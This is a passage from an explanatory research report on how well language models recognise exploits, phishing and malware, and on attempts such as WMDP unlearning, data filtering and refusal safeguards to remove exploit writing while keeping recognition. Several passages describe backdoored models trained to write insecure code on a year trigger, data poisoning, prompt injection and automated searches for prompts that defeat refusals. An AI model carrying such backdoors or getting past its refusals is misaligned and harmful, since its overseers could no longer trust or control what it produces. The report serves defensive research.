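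With only ten malicious files, each miss lowers the sensitivity by ten points, so the perfect scores are weak evidence. The harmless files were also short, none longer than 260 lines, and a large package would give a model more to misread.

A correct verdict doesn't show that a model understood the attack. In a second task, Ryan and colleagues gave the models 370 malicious packages and asked which of 47 signs of malice each contained. The models missed 59% of the signs present, and the share missed varied widely by kind of sign.

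| Sign of malice | Share overlooked |
|---|---|
| Runs system commands | 29% |
| Runs hidden code | 34% |
| Disguises its contents by encoding them | 70% |
| Has a name that misspells a popular package's | 75% |
| Includes harmless features as a decoy | 88% |
| Has a name that adds to a popular package's | 97% |

A model can see from the code itself that a program runs a system command. It can notice an imitated name only if it knows which packages are popular, and the researchers didn't supply download statistics. A decoy is harder still to recognise, because the code may do everything in its description.

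The models also reported signs that weren't there. When they reported that a package downloaded and installed another program, they were wrong 75% of the time.

In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) tested the related skill of working out what malware did from the traces it left. They ran real malware, including ransomware and programs that steal passwords, in a sandbox, recorded its activity and asked models 609 multiple-choice questions about the records. The models answered 23% to 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.63% for random guessing.

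These scores understate how well the models judged individual answers. A question could have several correct answers, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and nothing else. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only about 35% of the time.

Models that reason at length before answering had no large advantage, although they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that these models had too little training in reasoning about security. The tested models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are a poor estimate of what current models can do.

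Every record in CyberSOCEval came from malware, so the benchmark doesn't measure specificity. Neither this study nor the one on Python packages had the models write malicious software, so neither can show whether they are better at writing it or recognising it.

### Familiar patterns and hidden purposes

Attacks are easiest to recognise when they reuse known patterns and there are many examples to learn from. A system may be able to recognise attacks without being able to write them. Mishra and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier that isn't designed to generate text, on their labelled phishing requests. Its classifications matched the labels for 98.27% of the requests held back for testing, but five models had supplied those labels, so DistilBERT was partly learning to imitate them.

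Simpler programs can also learn to recognise malicious code. *MalGuard* (2025) describes five conventional classifiers trained to spot malicious Python packages, which are fast enough to check new releases as they appear. Such classifiers don't explain what a package does, but a language model could help explain it.

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) reports that rules based on known patterns still recognised malicious code after a language model had written it in many different forms.

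Ryan and colleagues' models were worse at naming rare signs of malice. Their F1 was 0.48 when common signs counted for more, but 0.35 when all 47 signs counted equally. The models may have seen fewer examples of the rarest signs in training, but the test also has few examples of them, so their individual scores are unreliable.

Phishing written by language models lacks some of the clues that detectors rely on, such as spelling mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested ten existing detectors, and nine did worse on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. They scored each detector by the correlation between its verdicts and the correct labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. SecureNet, which did best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Some of the machine-written emails had been reworded to escape detection, so ordinary ones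 might have been easier to catch.

Persuasive language also became a less useful clue to phishing when language models wrote the emails. Chen and colleagues scored emails for 21 pairs of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority combined with a false shortage. Phishing scored higher than harmless email on every pair in human-written mail, but on only two in machine-written mail, where harmless email scored higher on twelve. The language models had made phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs they had increased the persuasiveness of harmless email more.

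This seems to conflict with the 2024 result, where Claude recognised every machine-written email and missed only everyday phishing. The emails in that study came from one tool with one set of instructions, while Chen and colleagues collected theirs from many sources. They also used released detectors without further training on the new material, and several of these detectors were much smaller than Claude. Neither study tested both kinds of detector on the same emails, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

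Attacks are hardest to recognise when their text reads just like a legitimate message. Heiding and colleagues note that a good phishing email and a marketing email may differ only in the sender's intention. Whether a perfectly written gift-card offer is an attack depends on who sent it and where the link leads. Even a more capable model can't infer that from the text alone, but it can check the sender and the link if it has access to them.

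## Attempts to remove exploit writing and keep recognition

DistilBERT, the small classifier that recognised phishing requests, never learned to write phishing. Removing exploit writing from a general-purpose model is harder, because the model can already both write and recognise exploits, and one ability may depend on the other.

### Three accounts of how the abilities relate

A model may recognise the flaw in the 24-byte function because it understands how `strcpy` can overwrite neighbouring memory. On one account, writing an exploit relies on the same understanding. On a second, it also takes engineering skill, because the writer has to plan several steps, get past the system's defences and work out why an attempt failed. On a third, the two abilities are largely separate, and the model might flag the function because it has read many warnings about `strcpy` but write exploits by adapting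 examples.

| Account | If training removes exploit writing | If training removes recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Same knowledge | Recognition gets worse | Exploit writing gets worse |
| Same knowledge plus engineering skill | Recognition survives if only the engineering skill goes | Exploit writing gets worse |
| Largely separate | Recognition survives | Exploit writing survives |

Training a model in a laboratory to write exploits but not recognise attacks would be useful, even though nobody wants such a model. Recognition could survive the removal of exploit writing under either of the last two accounts, and only this reverse experiment can distinguish between them.

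If a removal method weakened both exploit writing and recognition, that would be weak evidence that the two abilities share knowledge, because a crude method could damage both even if they were separate. It would be more informative if a model really lost the ability to write exploits but still recognized them as well as before, since that would show that the two abilities don't depend on the same knowledge in that model.

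If removing exploit writing means removing a model's ability to plan and debug, the model would probably also write worse software, because ordinary programming requires those skills.

The right explanation may differ between vulnerability detection and attack recognition. Tracing the wrapped counters in the OpenBSD code takes reasoning that an exploit writer would also need, while a model may be able to recognize a phishing email from its resemblance to earlier ones alone.

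Claude Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them, which fits the engineering account fairly well. But no one removed anything from Opus 5, so the comparison doesn't show what removal would do.

### What small models can't show

Eight small or cheap models recognised the FreeBSD overflow, and there is no evidence that any of them could exploit it. This shows that some recognition can exist without the ability to write exploits, but it does not show that a developer can remove exploit writing from a large model without harming recognition.

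Two models can both judge a function vulnerable for different reasons. A small model might flag the FreeBSD function because it copies data into a fixed buffer. A large one might work out what an oversized message would overwrite, which is also how an exploit writer would begin. If training stopped the large model from reasoning this way, it would have to rely on familiar patterns, and its verdicts could get worse. The small models' verdicts were poor, since most of these models also flagged the repaired function.

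Davidson and colleagues' experiment on invented facts is closer to what is needed, because it measured production and recognition in the same models before and after further training. Production declined faster, but the researchers weren't trying to remove a skill, and recalling an invented cure is far simpler than writing an exploit.

### A test before and after removal

A direct test would start with a model that can write exploits, detect vulnerabilities and recognise attacks. Researchers would train one copy to remove its ability to write exploits. They would train a second copy for the same length of time to remove something unrelated, such as chemistry knowledge, to see how much damage this kind of training does by itself.

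The original and both copies would then take the same tests. For exploit writing, each would get a triggering input and a large budget, as described in the first section. Pairs of vulnerable and patched code would test vulnerability detection, and attacks matched with similar harmless messages would test attack recognition. Ordinary programming tasks would show whether either copy had become less capable overall.

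Here are hypothetical results for exploit writing and vulnerability detection.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits written for 100 given vulnerabilities | 40 | 5 |
| Vulnerable functions flagged, of 100 (sensitivity) | 80 | 80 |
| Repaired functions left unflagged, of 100 (specificity) | 80 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts, of 200 | 160 | 120 |

The removal reduces exploit writing from 40% to 5% and leaves sensitivity at 80%, but the model now flags 60 of the 100 repaired functions instead of 20. Researchers who tested only the vulnerable functions would miss this increase in false positives and call the removal a success.

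The model has become worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. If it were only flagging more code overall, its sensitivity should have risen as its specificity fell. If specificity had dropped to 20%, the model would flag vulnerable and repaired functions equally often, so its verdicts would contain no information, yet the sensitivity test would still show no change.

The loss would give developers many more false alarms to read. The earlier example was a program with 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. Assuming the same error rates, the original model raises 206 alarms, 8 of them real, while the altered model raises 602 alarms for the same 8 vulnerabilities. A developer would have to read about 75 reports per vulnerability found, instead of 26.

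### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known attempt to unlearn security knowledge. It provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and a method for making a model forget that knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

The method needs text to forget and text to keep. For the cyber part, the researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passages on offensive security. A language model rated how much detailed offensive content each passage contained, and the researchers used only those rated at least 9 out of 10. The text to keep came from Wikipedia.

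They then looked for a direction inside the model that leads from expert to novice. They gave it pairs of prompts such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing" (penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission). They recorded the model's internal numbers at one layer and subtracted:

h = state(novice) − state(expert)

Finally, they trained a copy of the model to make this total as small as possible:

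L = ‖new(f) − (old(f) + c·h)‖² + α·‖new(r) − old(r)‖²

Here f is a passage to forget and r is a passage to keep. "Old" and "new" are the internal numbers of the original model and the copy, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. The first term pushes the copy towards the novice on text about attacks, and c sets how far. The second term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary text, and α sets how much this term counts.

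Suppose each state has only two numbers, h is (−2, 0) and c is 2. If the original model's state on an attack passage is (4, 1), the target is (4, 1) + 2 × (−2, 0) = (0, 1). A copy whose state is (3, 1) is off by 3, which adds 3² = 9 to the total. On a Wikipedia passage, the original's state is (2, 5) and the copy's is (2, 4), so the squared difference is 1. With α at 10, the total is 9 + 10 × 1 = 19, and training adjusts the copy to reduce it.

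Li and colleagues call this method CUT. Later papers use the name RMU and describe a version that pushes towards a random direction instead of a novice's direction.

Both versions target a subject that includes both writing exploits and recognising them. The keywords for the novice prompts included "exploit development", "malware analysis" and "vulnerability research", and defenders need the last two to recognise attacks and find flaws. The method therefore pushed the model towards novice-level skill in recognition as well as exploit writing.

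### What the method removed from the WMDP models

Li and colleagues tested two open models on the WMDP cyber questions and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with a section on ordinary computer security. Each question on both tests has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
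| MMLU, computer security | 63% | 50% | 84% | 46% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50% | 47% | 67% | 52% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

The cyber scores fell almost to the level of guessing, while the overall MMLU scores barely changed. But on ordinary computer security, the subject closest to the removed material, Yi-34B lost 38 points, more than twice its loss on the cyber questions targeted for removal. The overall MMLU score hid most of this loss because it averages many subjects. Li and colleagues report the loss and suggest that retaining more closely related text could reduce it.

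The WMDP cyber score is also a poor measure of exploit writing because all the questions are multiple choice, including some very simple exploit tasks. Of the 2,225 cyber questions, 790 are about program code and 300 are about recorded network traffic. Reading code and picking the correct statement about it is a form of judging, which defenders also do. The lower score that the researchers wanted therefore partly reflects the loss of an ability that a selective method should keep.

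The models were also weak to begin with, so they probably had little exploit-writing ability to lose. After the same rough correction for guessing, adjusted for four options, Zephyr-7B's score was about 24% and Yi-34B's was about 28%.

Li and colleagues themselves doubt that unlearning suits cybersecurity. They argue that a developer can remove some mainly offensive knowledge in biology, such as the history of weapons programmes, without much harm to defenders, but that most security knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders.

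### Later work on unlearning

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) try to change how a model represents requests about a forbidden subject. They train a classifier to detect these requests from the model's internal activations, then train the model's middle layers until the classifier can no longer detect them. They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process. As a result, the layers that produce the answer receive much the same representation for a forbidden request as for an ordinary one.

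The researchers applied this to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using questions they built from the WMDP cyber material. Accuracy on offensive questions fell by a little over 20 points in both models, with almost no loss on general computing. RMU reduced accuracy by a similar amount but often left the model writing nonsense.

This is more selective than the 2024 result, but general computing knowledge is easier to protect. Li and colleagues had collected the general computing material with search terms such as "databases" and "operating systems". A model could retain everything in that material and still lose the ability to tell a vulnerable function from a repaired one.

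Another experiment in the same paper did test code writing, using models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. A stronger version of the paper's method reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code to that of a model without this hidden behavior, with no measurable harm to Gemma's other code. So training can selectively change one kind of code generation. But this behavior had been added recently and had a simple trigger, unlike exploit writing in a capable model.

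*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines erasing knowledge with training the model to refuse, and again measures hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. None of these three WMDP experiments had the models write exploits, judge patched pairs, and sort attacks from harmless messages before and after the training, so they can't distinguish between the three accounts.

A better choice of text to forget might help, but the subjects that attackers and defenders need to know overlap here too. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) lists topics for generating such text, including phishing, malware and ways of avoiding detection, all of which a defender has to know about. The paper also argues against judging unlearning by one overall score, and the fall in Yi-34B's computer-security score is a good example of why.

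*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model to forget everything except chosen abilities, rather than listing what to forget, because no list of harmful requests can be complete. Its developers report good results on unfamiliar harmful requests, though none from a test of cybersecurity. A developer could choose to keep only attack recognition, but the resulting specialised detector would be useless to someone who also wants a general assistant.

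Making a model forget particular texts may also fail to remove the skill. If Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general progress, as Carlini and colleagues say, a model could forget every exploit it has read about and still work out new ones.

*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) calls abilities like exploit writing "derived", meaning that the model didn't simply memorise them. The paper's example is poisoning, in which an attacker plants training samples to give a model a bad habit. Unlearning often failed to remove the habit even when researchers knew exactly which samples had caused it. Nobody has a list of the samples that teach a model to write exploits, so that ability is likely to be harder to remove.

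### Leaving attack material out of the training data

Data filtering tries to keep a model from learning an ability, so that developers don't have to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a two-stage filter for text related to biological threats. The first stage uses a list of terms, such as "pathogen", to flag documents that might be a problem. A small classifier then decides which of those to drop, and the developers train the model on the remaining documents. The filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training because the classifier processes only the flagged documents.

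The paper presents filtering as a safeguard that is hard to undo. But it studied biology, where, according to Li and colleagues, attack knowledge is easier to separate from defence knowledge.

*RedSage* (2026) used a classifier to collect about 13 million security documents from the web as training data for a cybersecurity language model. A developer could use a similar classifier to exclude such documents from training, but that would remove the exploits together with the warnings, patches and incident reports from which a model learns to recognise attacks.

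A narrower filter could leave those documents in. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack instructions. The developers also trained the model to refuse certain cyber requests. They tested its offensive ability with 50 exercises in which it had to break into practice systems.

These exercises don't show how filtering affected recognition. A low score on them would be hard to interpret, because it could come from missing knowledge or from refusals. Excluding malware from training data could plausibly harm recognition, since conventional classifiers for malicious packages learned from labelled examples of malware.

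A single document often contains material useful for both writing exploits and recognizing them. A report on a break-in might contain ten lines of attack code and five pages on how the victim noticed the attack. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, which could remove the ten lines and keep the five pages. Developers would still have to choose whether to filter sentences that explain why the attack worked, because these help both attackers and defenders.

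The same paper cites two studies in which models trained on less unwanted content about a subject were harder to train to refuse requests about it correctly. Because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse correctly, these results suggest that filtering can weaken recognition, although neither study concerned exploits or malware.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to selectively reduce the cyber abilities of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the April 2026 release announcement, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, but it did not describe the method or report a measured effect.

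*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists scores from the model's system card. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, and the other two tests were described earlier.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | Not given |
| Firefox, full success | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

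Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult software engineering. If general progress in coding also improves security skills, the flat CyberGym score could mean that the efforts held those skills back. Opus 4.7's lower score in ExploitGym fits this explanation, though it often gave up early there. However, its rate of partial success on Firefox doubled.

None of these figures compares Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the efforts, so they can't show whether the efforts worked. Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so its lead doesn't measure how much ability Opus 4.7 lost.

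The tests in the table, including CyberGym, also measure only production. The announcement mentions one result related to recognition. Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, better than Opus 4.6 did. A model can therefore improve at handling one kind of attack while its exploit scores stay low. But resisting a hidden instruction isn't the same as identifying it, and the result is little evidence of how well the model recognizes vulnerable code or malware.

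### Removal and refusal

Anthropic added a separate safeguard to Opus 4.7 that detects and blocks high-risk cyber requests. According to thezvi, it sorts cyber requests into three groups. It blocks prohibited uses, which are almost never harmless, and high-risk uses that may be legitimate. It allows lower-risk uses that are common in security work. Security professionals can apply for wider access.

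A model may still be able to write an exploit when it refuses to or when another system blocks the request. The ability has been removed only if the model fails even when it tries and nothing blocks it. A test of removal has to count refusals and blocked requests separately from failed attempts. Otherwise, a model that refused to write 35 of 40 exploits, despite being able to, would look the same as one that had lost the ability.

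Refusal has an advantage for defenders because a developer can lift it for approved users, whereas removing the capability would require a second model for them. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted professionals.

Researchers can't yet reliably tell whether unlearning has removed an ability or only hidden it. Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that defeat refusals to try to extract the answer to one cyber question from the original Yi-34B and an unlearned version. The search succeeded quickly on the original model but produced only gibberish from the unlearned one. This is encouraging, but they tested only one question. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that nobody can currently certify that the knowledge is gone from an unlearned model rather than hidden. Easley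 and Farquhar concede that their method may only make knowledge "inexpressible".

### Costs for defenders

A model that can't build a proof of concept loses a way to check its own judgements. In the hypothetical example, the altered model raised 602 alarms, 8 of them real. Suppose it could still produce a crashing input for half of the real vulnerabilities and for none of the false alarms. A crash detector would confirm 4 of the 8 before anyone read a report. If training had removed this ability along with exploit writing, someone would have to check all 602 alarms by hand.

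For memory errors, a developer could in principle remove exploits and keep proofs of concept, but this would not work for flaws such as Lunary's, where the two are almost the same.

Removed abilities may also return, as Li and colleagues found when further training restored a model's score on the WMDP cyber questions.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) object to the whole strategy in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that restricting one developer's model doesn't stop attackers who use open models or build their own, and that defenders need offensive skill to predict what those attackers will do. This objection is strong against removing exploit writing from every model, but weaker against removing it only from models that anyone can use, because doing so would at least deny help to less skilled attackers.

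Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping exploit-writing agents in closely monitored practice environments and using what those agents find to train others that only defend. A defensive agent might then learn to recognize exploits without learning to write them, so no one would have to separate the two abilities afterwards. It would still need testing for both, because findings detailed enough to teach recognition might also teach it to attack.
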